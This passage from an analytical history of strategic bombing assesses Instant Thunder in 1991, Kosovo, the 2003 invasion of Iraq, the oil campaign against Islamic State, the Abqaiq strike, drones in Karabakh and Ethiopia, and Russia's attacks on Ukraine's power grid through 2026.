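Warden's group called its plan Instant Thunder, to contrast it with the slow escalation of Rolling Thunder in Vietnam. According to Cody's *AWPD-42 to Instant Thunder* (1996), the plan listed 84 targets and began with six days of strategic attack totaling 4,200 sorties. Later phases covered the Iraqi army and the reoccupation of Kuwait, but Warden doubted they would be necessary. He forecast a "high probability" of a coup against Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, after six to nine days, and thought Saddam would otherwise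 be asking for peace. He expected to lose 20 aircraft.

Other commanders were sceptical. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked, "OK, day 6. What now?" Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the coalition's air forces, was more worried about the 27 Iraqi divisions in Kuwait, which might invade Saudi Arabia. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who took charge of the planning in Riyadh, said "six days is dumb." Horner and Glosson kept most of Warden's ideas but made them the opening phase of a longer campaign. The target list had grown to 481 by 15 January 1991.

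Nine days after the bombing began on 17 January, Saddam was firmly in power and had not asked for terms. The war lasted 43 days and included a ground offensive. Kurds and Shiites rose against Saddam only after the army's defeat, and he crushed them. Warden had hedged by saying that Saddam might survive without being a threat to his neighbours. Still, Instant Thunder specified a mechanism, a deadline and an outcome, and the deadline and the predicted coup were wrong.

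### How often the bombs hit

Only about 8 percent of the munitions that the coalition dropped were guided. These included more than 9,300 laser-guided bombs, over twice the number of guided munitions that American aircraft dropped on North Vietnam in the last ten months of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Air Force illustrates the difference between guided and unguided bombs with two sets of 12 actual sorties. The aircraft with guided bombs attacked 26 targets, and those with unguided bombs attacked two. The investigators picked these sorties as examples, so they don't show the average difference, but a planner in 1943 could not have found any 12 sorties like those with guided bombs.

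The weapons were still less accurate than the Pentagon and their manufacturers claimed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, put the F-117's hit rate at 41 to 60 percent, against an official claim of 80 percent. Even at GAO's rates, three to five bombs would give a 90 percent chance of a hit, for which AWPD-1 had allowed 220 bombers.

However, one hit often does not destroy a target. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. The guided munitions alone weighed as much as about eleven of the 2,000-pound bombs that F-117s carried, far more than the slogan "one target, one bomb" implied.

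### What the strikes hit and what followed

The table summarises what the U.S. Air Force found about the main strategic targets.

| Target system | Damage | Effect on the war |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 88 percent of generating capacity out of use by 9 February | Government and army switched to backup generators |
| Oil refineries | 93 percent of capacity out of use by day 34 | No major fuel shortage in the army |
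| Bridges and railways towards Kuwait | All important bridges down | Iraqis found many ways round; the war was too short for much effect |
| Communications | Capacity much reduced | Baghdad never completely lost touch with Kuwait |
| Nuclear weapons programme | Most of it survived | UN inspectors later destroyed more than the bombing had |
| Mobile missile launchers | Few destroyed, if any | Iraq fired its last missiles on 25 February |

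The investigators noticed that bombing worked best on targets that could not move, hide or adapt, such as power stations. Iraq, however, had dispersed and concealed its nuclear programme after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981. The planners' list on the eve of war contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty. During the war Iraq also moved equipment out of the buildings the coalition did know about, so some of the most accurate bombing hit nearly empty buildings.

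The investigators also suggested that strategic bombing tends to succeed quickly or not at all, unless the attacker is willing to wreck most of a country's industry. Iraq fits this pattern, but Germany is a counterexample because the oil campaign of 1944 needed more than four months of repeated raids to bring synthetic fuel production close to zero.

### Electricity

No earlier campaign had shut down a national power system so cheaply. Griffith (1994), in *Attacking Electrical Power*, counts 215 sorties. AWPD-1 had allowed 54,000 for Germany's 50 power stations. (Cruise missiles made about 60 more strikes on the Iraqi system.)

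Most cities in central and southern Iraq were dark by the second night of the strikes, even though the country had a lot of spare generating capacity. It had 9,500 megawatts but used only about half of that in 1990. The first strikes put some 55 percent out of use, leaving about 4,300 megawatts, or nine-tenths of what the country had been using. On those figures alone, Iraqis might have had only a mild shortage.

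The cushion failed because aircraft also hit the transformers and switchyards that connected power stations to users. As with Germany's railways, damage to the network kept undamaged parts from being used. At several large plants, most of the generators survived the first attacks but could not deliver power. Operators also shut down equipment to protect it. The manager of the large Nasiriyah plant disconnected it from the grid on 19 January, although it could still have produced electricity. By the end of the war Iraq was generating less than 300 megawatts, and Griffith reports that the grid could carry only a quarter of what it had carried before.

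The blackout achieved much less militarily. The planners hoped it would disrupt radars, communications and the leadership. According to a Pentagon study, it helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks, but the U.S. Air Force found no hard evidence that it had hampered Iraq's leaders or changed what people thought of them. Griffith was a prisoner in Baghdad from January to March 1991, and most places where the Iraqis held him had no power. But the military intelligence bunker had lights, heating and a working kitchen, and guards took him to his cell in another intelligence building in an electric lift.

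Griffith argues that armed forces use little of a country's electricity, get priority for whatever remains after an attack, and have their own generators. He concludes that the only sound reason to attack a power system is to slow weapons production in a long war against a country that gets little help from abroad. Iraq fought in 1991 with weapons it already had, so this reason did not apply. Griffith underrates the confusion that losing power causes in the first hours, when Iraq most needed its air defences, but that advantage to the attacker lasts only until the generators start.

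### Refineries and the army in Kuwait

The coalition needed very few guided weapons to stop Iraq from refining oil, because those weapons could hit the distillation towers at its three big refineries. But Iraq had huge stocks of fuel. Aircraft dropping mostly unguided bombs on the storage tanks flew fewer than 400 sorties and destroyed about a fifth of the fuel and lubricants at refineries and main depots.

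The Iraqi army could also use Kuwait's refineries and fuel stocks, and it burned little fuel because it was sitting in trenches. Unlike the German army in 1944, it had to keep moving only in the last four days of the war. The U.S. Air Force thought the Iraqis still had enough diesel for weeks or even months when the ground offensive began. The investigators reasonably defended the attacks on oil as a hedge against a longer war, but they conceded that the attacks had no significant military result.

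Direct attack did much more to the troops in Kuwait. Only about 15 percent of the coalition's strikes on surface targets were against Warden's inner rings or military stores, and many of the rest were against the Iraqi army. From February, crews used 500-pound laser-guided bombs to destroy individual tanks dug into the sand. By the start of the ground offensive, the front-line units had lost more than half their equipment, and many soldiers were waiting to surrender. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than half of its equipment, and a good part of the force escaped.

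### The government in Baghdad

Warden's central ring proved the hardest to attack. Planners first targeted telephone exchanges and transmitters, but Iraq's communications had more spare routes than they expected, and fibre-optic cables were hard to cut. The list of communications targets grew from 56 to nearly 150. Pilots brought down spans of two bridges in Baghdad because planners believed cables ran underneath. On 25 February Saddam could apparently still order his army to leave Kuwait.

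Nobody knows how much the roughly 850 strikes on leadership and communications disrupted the Iraqi government, because the American investigators had no access to its records. *Surveying Gulf War Airpower* (1993), an article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, suggests that the bombing's indirect effects, which are harder to measure, may have mattered more than its direct ones.

### Repair and the cost to civilians

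Greenpeace estimated that bombing killed 2,278 Iraqi civilians, a small number for such a heavy campaign. The worst single incident came on 13 February, when two guided bombs hit their aim point, the roof of a Baghdad bunker that planners took for a command post. Families were sleeping on its upper level. Iraqi sources said 200 to 300 civilians died, including more than 100 children. From then on, the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, personally reviewed every target in central Baghdad.

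Far more people died after the war. Without electricity, Iraq could not purify water or treat sewage, and doctors reported sharp rises in cholera, typhoid and gastroenteritis among children. An estimate based on household interviews put the extra deaths between April and December 1991 at 70,000 to 90,000, at least about 30 times the number Greenpeace attributed directly to bombs. Officers quoted in a press report on the Global Policy Forum website said the worst suffering came from guided weapons that struck power stations, refineries and transport as intended.

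The planners wanted the damage to be easy to repair, so their policy was to hit transformers and switchyards and spare boilers and generator halls. Crews hit both kinds of target about equally often. Not everyone had understood the policy, and targeting officers had learned to prefer large aiming points.

The U.S. Air Force objected to blaming the bombing alone for the later deaths. UN sanctions were still in force, and Saddam gave officials and the capital priority and refused the UN's conditions for selling oil to buy food and medicine. The objection is fair as far as blame goes, and these other causes also mean that no estimate can cleanly separate deaths caused by the bombing from the rest. But the planners had expected the coalition to help a new government in Baghdad restore electricity quickly. They were relying on the same mistaken prediction that Saddam would fall, and civilians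 suffered when he stayed in power.

Outsiders initially predicted that Baghdad's main power plant would need two years to recover, but by mid-1992 engineers reportedly had it running at 90 percent of its pre-war capacity, and the capital had no blackouts that summer. By October, refineries were meeting Iraq's own needs and exporting to Jordan. The repairs came too late to affect the 43-day war or to help many civilians.

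### A revolution in military affairs?

Victory in 1991 convinced many officers that warfare had changed fundamentally, an idea that became known as the revolution in military affairs. The Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov had predicted something similar in the early 1980s, arguing that better ways of finding and tracking targets would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive and bring them close to nuclear weapons in effect. In March 1991 General Merrill McPeak, the US Air Force chief of staff, said that stealth and guided bombs together had "the potential to revolutionize warfare". He also said he was privately convinced that air power had defeated an army in the field for the first time in history.

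Claims about potential are hard to refute, and Cohen's investigators asked for more evidence. They pointed out that past military revolutions had usually required new organisation and ideas as well as new weapons. In 1940 Germany had fewer tanks than its opponents in France, but it won by concentrating them in armoured divisions with radios. In 1991 the coalition had new weapons, but its ideas about vital targets went back to the 1930s. Iraq's air force had barely fought, so nobody knew how the weapons would fare against a capable opponent.

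Bloomgarden and Conetta (1994), in *Air Power Promises and Modernization Trends after Operation Desert Storm*, identify three expectations that enthusiasts drew from the war: that the United States could achieve limited aims with quick raids, win through strategic bombing, and dominate ground battles from the air. They quote Cohen's more careful conclusion that if a revolution was to occur, "someone must make it". GAO notes that the Pentagon's 1993 review of American forces had already cited the performance of laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft in the war when recommending what to buy. GAO thought that the unusual conditions in Iraq limited the lessons that could be drawn from the war.

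In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that superior technology alone could not explain the coalition's low death rate. Fewer than one soldier in 3,000 was killed, less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Some American marines fought in much older tanks or thinly armoured vehicles and also suffered few losses. Biddle argued that bombing could not explain the low death rate either, because many Iraqi armoured units survived the air campaign and stood and fought.

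Biddle argues that the technology was so deadly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. They piled up sand around their tanks instead of digging them in below ground level, and the sand marked the tanks' positions without stopping American shells. Their forward troops often failed to warn the main force, so the Americans caught some crews outside their vehicles. Biddle tested the argument with computer simulations of a tank battle known as 73 Easting. American losses in the simulations rose sharply when he corrected the Iraqi mistakes, and also when he removed the Americans' technical advantages.

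If Biddle is right, technology and skill multiply each other's effects, and a forecaster cannot predict what a weapon will do without judging how skilled the defenders are. His simulation depends on its assumptions, and he concentrated on ground combat, so he did not show that a more skilful Iraq could have kept its power stations running. His argument is much stronger for mobile armies than for refineries. A skilful defender cannot hide a refinery but can repair it, defend it and keep stocks, and Iraq had large stocks.

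### Kosovo: a few days become 78

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia to stop its forces from attacking and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a Serbian province. Western governments expected President Slobodan Milosevic to give in within a few days. On the first evening the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said she did not see it as a long-term operation. The bombing lasted 78 days, during which Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo.

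NATO first bombed air defences and military targets, then gradually added economic ones. Its aircraft disabled both of Serbia's oil refineries, at Pancevo and Novi Sad, and destroyed the Danube bridges at Novi Sad. Fuel still arrived from abroad, and the army in Kosovo, which hid its vehicles and set out decoys, needed little. On 2 May aircraft scattered conductive filaments over switchyards, short-circuiting the grid and blacking out about 70 percent of Serbia. Engineers soon restored most of the supply, so later that month NATO hit the power system with explosive bombs, which caused longer power cuts and left many people short of water.

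Milosevic accepted terms on 3 June. His reasons are still in dispute (Smith 2026, *Regime Change from the Sky*). Those who credit the attacks on infrastructure note that the heaviest strikes on the power system came shortly before he gave in. He may also have feared that refusing would bring heavier bombing, and economic strain was adding to political pressure at home.

Pape, by contrast, emphasises the fear of invasion. President Bill Clinton had said on 18 May that he had not ruled out any option, and NATO was enlarging its force in neighbouring Macedonia. But no government had approved an invasion, which would have taken months to prepare. Others emphasise the role of Russia, Serbia's most important diplomatic supporter. The Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, delivered the terms with the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, which showed Milosevic that Russia would not get him a better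 deal. But Russia had never offered to fight for him, so losing its support may only have removed his reasons for waiting.

All these pressures peaked within about a month, so we can't tell from the timing how much each one mattered. The allies' terms had also changed. Before the war they had wanted free movement for NATO troops throughout Yugoslavia, the federation that Serbia dominated, and a process that might have led to Kosovo's independence after three years. In June they dropped the first demand, left Kosovo's final status open and put the province under United Nations administration. These changes made it easier for Milosevic to concede, but he still lost control of Kosovo.

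Of the air campaigns since 1943, Kosovo came closest to being decisive on its own. NATO won its main demand without a ground campaign, against a small and isolated country whose government was not fighting for its survival. The bombing probably also depended on diplomacy and the threat of invasion. Smith notes that Milosevic fell from power only in October 2000, through domestic politics, so the campaign gives little support to Warden's belief that strikes on the inner rings would bring down a leader within days.

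### "Shock and awe"

The same hope returned in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq. In a 1996 book, Harlan Ullman and James Wade had popularised the phrase "shock and awe" and argued that a fast and overwhelming enough attack could destroy an enemy's will to resist. In January 2003 Ullman told CBS that such an attack, which would cut off power and water, would leave the Iraqis physically and psychologically exhausted within two to five days. The heavy bombing began on 21 March, a day after ground troops had crossed the border. It disrupted Iraq's command, but the government fell only when American troops took Baghdad on 9 April. American planners left most of the power grid alone, so Ullman could say that nobody had carried out the attack he described. About two-thirds of the munitions were guided, compared with roughly a third in Kosovo and 8 percent in 1991, yet it still took a ground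 advance to remove Saddam, and years of insurgency followed.

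## 2015 to 2020: Islamic State's oil, the Abqaiq attack and the Karabakh war

The insurgency that followed the invasion of Iraq helped to produce Islamic State, an armed group that by late 2014 ruled millions of people in Iraq and Syria. It taxed them, seized the cash in their banks and sold them oil at marked-up prices. An American-led coalition began bombing its oil business in September 2014. The aircraft mostly hit small refineries and other easily identified fixed sites, and Islamic State restarted production within days. Ash Carter, the American defence secretary, later told Congress that this approach "proved to not be very effective", according to *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (2021), a history by Tarini, Haberman and Zeman for the research organisation RAND.

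### Operation Tidal Wave II

In a May 2015 raid targeting Abu Sayyaf, who ran Islamic State's oil business, American special forces captured documents that explained how it worked. Analysts used them to look for equipment that would be hard to replace. On 21 October the coalition began Operation Tidal Wave II, named after the 1943 raid on Ploesti. A spokesman said the aim was to shut the oil facilities "down completely", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coalition Targeting ISIS's Oil*.

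The planners wanted each hit to stop production for six months to a year. In the simple model of repairs, if each repair took six months instead of five days, the same number of hits would keep about 36 times as much capacity offline.

The first targets included plants that separate gas from crude oil, and tanker trucks. The coalition had left the trucks alone until then because most of the drivers were civilians trying to earn a living. On 16 November 2015 its aircraft dropped leaflets telling drivers to leave, and destroyed 116 trucks about an hour later. According to MPR News' *Hitting ISIS where it hurts by striking oil trucks* (2015), pilots fired warning shots near a few drivers who had stayed, and killed none. Six days later aircraft destroyed another 283 trucks.

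Wells were harder to put out of use because Islamic State could simply fit a new pipe. From August 2016, crews attacked more than 900 wells, setting the bombs to explode after a short delay so that the blast also wrecked the underground casing.

Islamic State adapted in ways similar to those Olson described. After the coalition had disabled most of the refineries, civilians set up thousands of crude stills along the roads near the Syrian oilfields. These stills refined most of the group's oil, and their owners paid tax to the group. The coalition destroyed about 700 stills. The group also learned that coalition commanders took more than two weeks to approve a planned target, so it moved its oil stores every two weeks. The air force responded by approving some targets in advance, and pilots attacked them with bombs left over from other missions.

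### Lost oil and lost territory

The coalition estimated that Islamic State's oil revenue fell from a peak of $50 million a month to less than $4 million in 2017. Its estimated total revenue also fell steeply, according to another RAND study cited by Tarini and colleagues.

| Year | Middle estimate ($ million) | Range from low to high ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,890 | 970 to 2,900 |
| 2015 | 1,700 | 1,035 to 2,400 |
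| 2016 | 870 | 520 to 870 |
| 2017 | 192 | no range |

The coalition's oil figure is hard to reconcile with the group's own records, which suggest that taxes brought in six times as much as oil. If oil had earned $50 million a month for a year, taxes at that ratio would have brought in $3.6 billion, more than the highest estimate of total revenue for any year. Either oil income was that high only briefly, or the coalition overestimated it, as Tarini and colleagues suspect.

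On the middle estimate, Islamic State's total revenue fell by about $1.5 billion between 2015 and 2017. If oil brought in a seventh of the 2015 total, losing all of it would explain only about a sixth of the fall. Even if oil earned $50 million a month, losing it would explain only two-fifths. Most of the fall therefore probably came from lost territory, because the group could tax only the people it ruled, and by June 2017 it held 36,200 square kilometres, down from 90,800. Bombing did not cause all of the fall in oil revenue either, since oil prices had dropped and Turkey was policing its border against smugglers.

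The lost income still hurt Islamic State. It reportedly cut its fighters' pay by as much as half, and some of them deserted. It also passed part of the loss on to the people under its rule by raising taxes and extorting more money. In 2016 the coalition also began bombing its stores of cash. Fighters scooped up the scattered notes with bucket loaders until the coalition changed its methods to burn the cash.

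The campaign took between 2,400 and 4,000 strikes (Tarini and colleagues give both figures) and required surveillance drones that front-line commanders wanted to keep. Air force officers replied that not striking the rear areas made the ground battles longer and bloodier. Iraqi and Syrian ground forces, with heavy air support, took Mosul in July 2017 and Raqqa that October. They would very probably have won without Tidal Wave II, though perhaps more slowly. It was at most decisive in combination, and it seems to have contributed much less to the victory than the air support for troops did.

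### Abqaiq and Khurais

On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi Arabia's oil processing plant at Abqaiq and its oilfield at Khurais. JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported 19 confirmed hits. The Houthis, an armed movement fighting Saudi Arabia in Yemen, claimed the attack, but American and Saudi officials blamed Iran.

Abqaiq is close to the kind of target that the Tactical School's instructors were looking for in the 1930s. It is the world's largest crude oil processing plant, and it removes gas and hydrogen sulphide so that ships can carry the oil. *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities* (Greenley, Ratner and Blanchard, 2019), a briefing for the US Congress, put the loss at 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half of Saudi output and about 5 percent of world supply. Analysts called it the largest oil supply disruption ever by volume. The price of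 Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose as much as 19.5 percent when trading opened.

| Date in 2019 | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 15 September | Khurais running again |
| 16 September | Abqaiq partly running |
| 18 September | 2 million of the lost 5.7 million barrels a day restored |
| Early October | Output back to 9.9 million barrels a day, as before the attack |
| End of November | Official target for restoring the full capacity of 12 million barrels a day |

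Most of these dates come from the head of Aramco, the state oil company, in S&P Global Platts' *Aramco may restore full Saudi crude production capacity earlier than end-Nov target* (2019). Output recovered before capacity because Saudi Arabia had not been using all of its capacity, so it could return to its old output with as much as 2.1 million barrels a day still out of action.

Until then, customers depended on stocks. Aramco said it had not missed or cancelled a single shipment to a foreign customer, NS Energy reported. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it is true, oil from storage must have filled much of the gap. If output rose steadily after 18 September and was back to normal by the end of the month, as the energy minister had promised, Saudi Arabia lost about 40 million barrels, or four days' normal production. A month after the attack, Brent was trading below its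 earlier price (DiPaola, 2019, *Saudi Aramco Says Damage From Drone Attacks That Plunged World Oil Market*).

Nineteen hits had briefly stopped more oil than any bombing campaign of the Second World War. But unlike the Allied bombers at Leuna, the attackers did not return during the repairs. To keep the plant shut, they would have had to get through its defences every week or two, and the defender now expected them.

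### What drones destroyed in Karabakh

Strategic attack played little part in the Nagorno-Karabakh war, which people cite most often as proof that drones decide wars. Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenian forces had controlled it since 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. After 44 days Armenia accepted a Russian-brokered truce and gave up much of the territory. Azerbaijan's main drones were the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which is piloted by radio and fires small guided missiles, and several types of Israeli loitering munition, which circle over an area and then crash into a target.

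Claims about the drones began before the fighting ended. A Washington Post headline said Azerbaijan's drones had "owned the battlefield", and other writers speculated that the tank was obsolete. A German military institute concluded that Germany's own forces would have had little chance against such an enemy. The Israeli missile-defence expert Uzi Rubin wrote that drones had ground down the Armenian army "to the point of impotence", so Azerbaijani troops could simply roll in.

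In *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, Hecht (2022) checked such claims against photographs and videos of destroyed Armenian equipment collected by Oryx, a group of independent researchers. The images document roughly 750 destroyed items, nearly 60 percent of the total claimed by Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev. Drones demonstrably destroyed 563 of them, of which 38 percent were artillery, 28 percent trucks, and 22 percent tanks and other armoured vehicles. Most of the strikes hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front line.

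Drones may have destroyed a smaller share than the 75 percent in the photographs, because they film their own strikes and artillery does not. The share could also be higher, because Azerbaijan may not have published every strike. Azerbaijan's official totals are no more reliable. It had claimed 61 air defence targets by 7 October and cut the figure to 27 two days later, but Aliyev's final total was 73.

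The proven losses average 13 items a day, a serious drain on a small army but hardly annihilation. Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed, and at least 2,900 of its soldiers died, compared with almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing. Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have succeeded as it did without drones, but that they were "not even close" to winning the war by themselves. In 2016 Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had forecast, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, that drones would not play a decisive role in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. That forecast holds only if "decisive" means decisive alone, since the drones were decisive in combination.

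### The case against a drone revolution

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) compared the Karabakh war with the wars in Libya and Syria to examine three common beliefs: that drones favour the attacker, help weak armies against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They found that the evidence supported none of these beliefs. Their study builds on Biddle's work, which had explained the one-sided result of the 1991 Gulf War partly by Iraqi mistakes.

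Their best evidence is that Azerbaijan used some of the same drones that air defences had shot down in Libya and Syria. Most of Armenia's missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Some could not track small, slow aircraft, and others could not reach the TB2's altitude. Azerbaijan also sent out old An-2 biplanes, converted to fly without pilots, as bait. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the biplanes, and Azerbaijan attacked the radars with missiles and loitering munitions. Later in the war, more modern missiles and Russian jamming equipment made the drones less effective, but there was too little of either, and it came too late.

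In the Karabakh war, too, drones helped the stronger side. Armenia and Azerbaijan spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much. Turkey also supplied Azerbaijan with drones, jamming units and experienced officers.

Close combat decided the most important battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the hilltop town of Shusha. Fog kept the drones away, and the attackers, supported by artillery, fought Armenian troops and tanks at close range in the streets. Armenia agreed to the truce soon after the town fell.

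Hecht agrees with most of this but puts less weight on Armenian carelessness. Calcara and colleagues fault the Armenians for moving in the open in daylight and hiding their vehicles badly. Hecht replies that the hills had little cover, that the drones' cameras found vehicles under nets and trees anyway, and that troops who stay hidden can't counter-attack. Hecht thinks only better air defence would have helped. Armenia apparently had just six Tor systems, the one type that seriously threatened the drones. Hecht's account of Karabakh seems more convincing, though it also supports the larger point that drones depend on a gap in the defences.

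Calcara and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the larger drones of their time. They left out the small ones that are now common on the battlefield in Ukraine, and their study came before Ukraine's long campaign of drone strikes on Russian refineries. The evidence about jamming concerns drones that pilots steer by radio, so it may not apply to weapons that find their own targets in the last part of their flight, when there is no such link to jam.

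### Ethiopia and the Houthis

In *The drone revolution?*, James Patton Rogers and James Wesley Hutto give the strongest reply to the sceptics. They accept that drones will not decide a war between two industrial states, such as Russia and Ukraine, but argue that drones can decide wars in which one side is weak or has little at stake. They offer two examples.

In late 2021 rebels from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, came within about 85 miles of the capital, and foreign governments told their citizens to leave. The Ethiopian government acquired armed drones from the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Iran. About a dozen at a time patrolled the only tarmac road that supplied the rebels and fired on any truck that used it. The rebels retreated some 270 miles and asked for a ceasefire. Rogers and Hutto think the drones saved the government, and they may be right. But government troops and allied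 militias were attacking at the same time, so here too the drones were decisive in combination with ground forces.

The Houthi campaign is harder for the sceptics to explain, because a poor militia used strategic attacks against a rich state. Between 2015 and 2022 the Houthis carried out more than 350 drone strikes and about 1,000 rocket and missile attacks, many of them on targets deep inside Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia agreed to a truce in 2022 and restored relations with Iran in 2023. According to the New York Times, an Iranian promise to stop the attacks was the deciding factor. Saudi Arabia had far better air defences than Armenia, but the weapons still reached Abqaiq.

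Drones were not the only cause of this, since rockets and missiles made up about three-quarters of the attacks. The truce also came two and a half years after Abqaiq, when the ground war had long been at a stalemate. Moderate damage might have been enough under Pape's formula, because Saudi Arabia could leave Yemen without endangering its own survival. It therefore stood to gain little by winning, and the damage from a few years of attacks could outweigh that gain.

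Rogers and Hutto explain their findings by the type of war and each side's aims. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three wars that Calcara and colleagues studied were civil wars with foreign intervention, and air defences shot down many drones in those too. The Tigrayan rebels, like the Armenians, had little that could stop a drone at medium altitude. The defender's ability to shoot down drones seems to matter at least as much as the type of war, though Saudi Arabia is the exception that neither side of the debate explains well.

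## 2022 to 2026: Russian strikes on Ukraine's electricity system

Russia has been striking Ukraine's electricity system since 2022, in the first long test of the target that the Tactical School's instructors ranked highest. The Allies never systematically bombed Germany's power stations, and the attacks on the Iraqi and Serbian grids lasted only weeks. Russia uses cruise and ballistic missiles and long-range drones that crash into their targets. Most of the drones fly to preset coordinates, so they are precision-guided, but few of the attacks count as autonomous strikes.

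### How a grid fails

Electricity is hard to store, so power stations have to produce what users consume at every moment. When they produce too little, the generators slow down, and protective equipment disconnects them before they break. Each disconnection makes the shortage worse, so a whole grid can fail within seconds. Operators prevent this by cutting off some users first, and most of Ukraine's power cuts are deliberate cuts of this kind.

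Ukraine started the war with a large surplus of generating capacity. It had about 38 gigawatts (GW) that did not depend on the weather, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Ukraine's energy security*, which draws on data from the Kyiv School of Economics and others. Wartime demand peaks at about 18 GW on cold days.

Electricity travels across Ukraine on lines at 330 or 750 kilovolts, and large transformers in substations step it down for regional networks. Replacing one of these transformers takes months because few factories make them, and moving one is hard because it can weigh 200 tonnes. Ukraine also inherited Soviet voltages, while most of the EU uses 400 and 220 kilovolts, so a spare from Western Europe often does not fit. Damage to substations can also force nuclear reactors to reduce power. *Holding the Grid* (2026), by the Ukrainian energy think tank DIXI GROUP,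 counts 12 mentions of such reductions in international inspectors' reports for 2025, up from three for 2024.

The grid also needs plants that can raise their output as demand rises each morning and evening. Reactors run best at a steady rate, so coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do this. If an attacker destroys those plants, a country can have enough electricity overnight but far too little in the early evening.

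### Four years of attacks

DIXI GROUP divides the campaign up to February 2026 into six phases. The last row of the table covers autumn 2026 and comes from ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026).

| Period | Main targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February to September 2022 | Refineries and fuel depots; ground troops also seized power stations | Petrol shortages |
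| October 2022 to March 2023 | Substations | Near-total blackout on 23 November |
| April 2023 to February 2024 | Fewer mass attacks, with more types of missile | Ukraine repaired some of the damage |
| March to December 2024 | Coal, gas and hydroelectric plants | 9 to 10 GW destroyed or damaged |
| January to September 2025 | Gas production | About 40 percent of output lost for a time |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | Gas, substations and city heating plants together | 7 GW shortfall in mid-January |
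| September to November 2026 | Substations | More than 1,000 strikes; scheduled cuts in most regions |

On 23 November 2022 Russia fired about 70 cruise missiles, of which Ukraine's air force said it shot down 51. The 19 or so that got through blacked out almost the entire country. Engineers reconnected it within days because most power stations could still run once the substation connections were restored.

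Ukraine lost 19 GW of generating capacity in the first year of the war, more of it to ground forces than to precision strikes. According to DIXI GROUP, the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant accounted for about 6 GW of the loss, and three coal plants in the occupied or contested east for another 5 GW.

The strikes of spring 2024 did much more damage to power stations and left Ukraine with about 12 GW of generating capacity. In *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024), the IEA warned that demand could reach 18.5 GW and exceed supply by as much as 6 GW. That winter passed without major blackouts. Crews had restored about 3 GW, and mild weather helped keep peak demand to 16.5 GW. In December 2024 the IEA warned of prolonged power cuts throughout 2025, and this forecast held up better. Ukrainian households went without electricity for 1,951 hours in 2025, an average of more than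 five hours a day, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*.

Russia was using far more weapons by 2025, when Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 attacks on energy sites, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. On 10 October 2025, by the air force's count, Ukraine stopped 405 of 465 drones and 15 of 32 missiles, but the rest cut off power to 800,000 people in Kyiv. If defenders stopped the same share of drones all year, about 6,500 got through. Ballistic missiles were harder to stop. The air force's figures imply interception rates of 37 percent in August 2025 and 6 percent in September.

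Russia began targeting gas production because gas heats Ukrainian cities and fuels many of the flexible power plants. Producers had fully recovered from the early 2025 strikes when an attack on 3 and 4 October shut down almost 60 percent of output. The IEA estimated that Ukraine would have to import at least another 4.4 billion cubic metres by March.

The winter of 2025–26 was the worst so far. In mid-January demand reached 18 GW, but the system could supply only about 11 GW, and some areas, including parts of Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concluded that Ukraine had avoided a system collapse.

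Ukraine lost 9 GW of generating capacity that winter and planned to restore 6.2 GW before the next one, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. If the losses came over five months and the repairs were to take seven, Russia was removing capacity about twice as fast as Ukraine expected to rebuild it. In earlier years, crews could catch up in summer, when people use less electricity.

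*Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in November that repeat Russian strikes were damaging equipment before crews had finished repairing it. Crews still reconnected almost 15 million customers that month, presumably some of them more than once (h.ua, *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України*, 2026). By 4 December the grid operator had extended round-the-clock schedules of power cuts to most regions (Vivdych, *Fix it, get hit again*, 2026).

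Most of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons both to hide damage from Russia and to emphasize it to donors. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych, 2025) relies largely on news reports and social media because the government restricts official data.

### What each adaptation achieved

The figures below come mainly from the IEA and DIXI GROUP. The estimate for scheduled cuts is from Vitalii Zaichenko, head of the high-voltage grid operator Ukrenergo, as quoted by a Russian state outlet (Mamrov 2026, *Энергосистема Украины потеряла около 50% мощностей*).

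| Adaptation | Measured effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair crews | About 3 GW restored before the winter of 2024–25 | Russia strikes repaired plants again |
| Spare transformers and mobile substations | Repairs take days instead of weeks | Many donated parts need re-engineering |
| Concrete and sandbag shelters | About half as much damage from indirect hits, in tests | Few can survive a direct missile strike |
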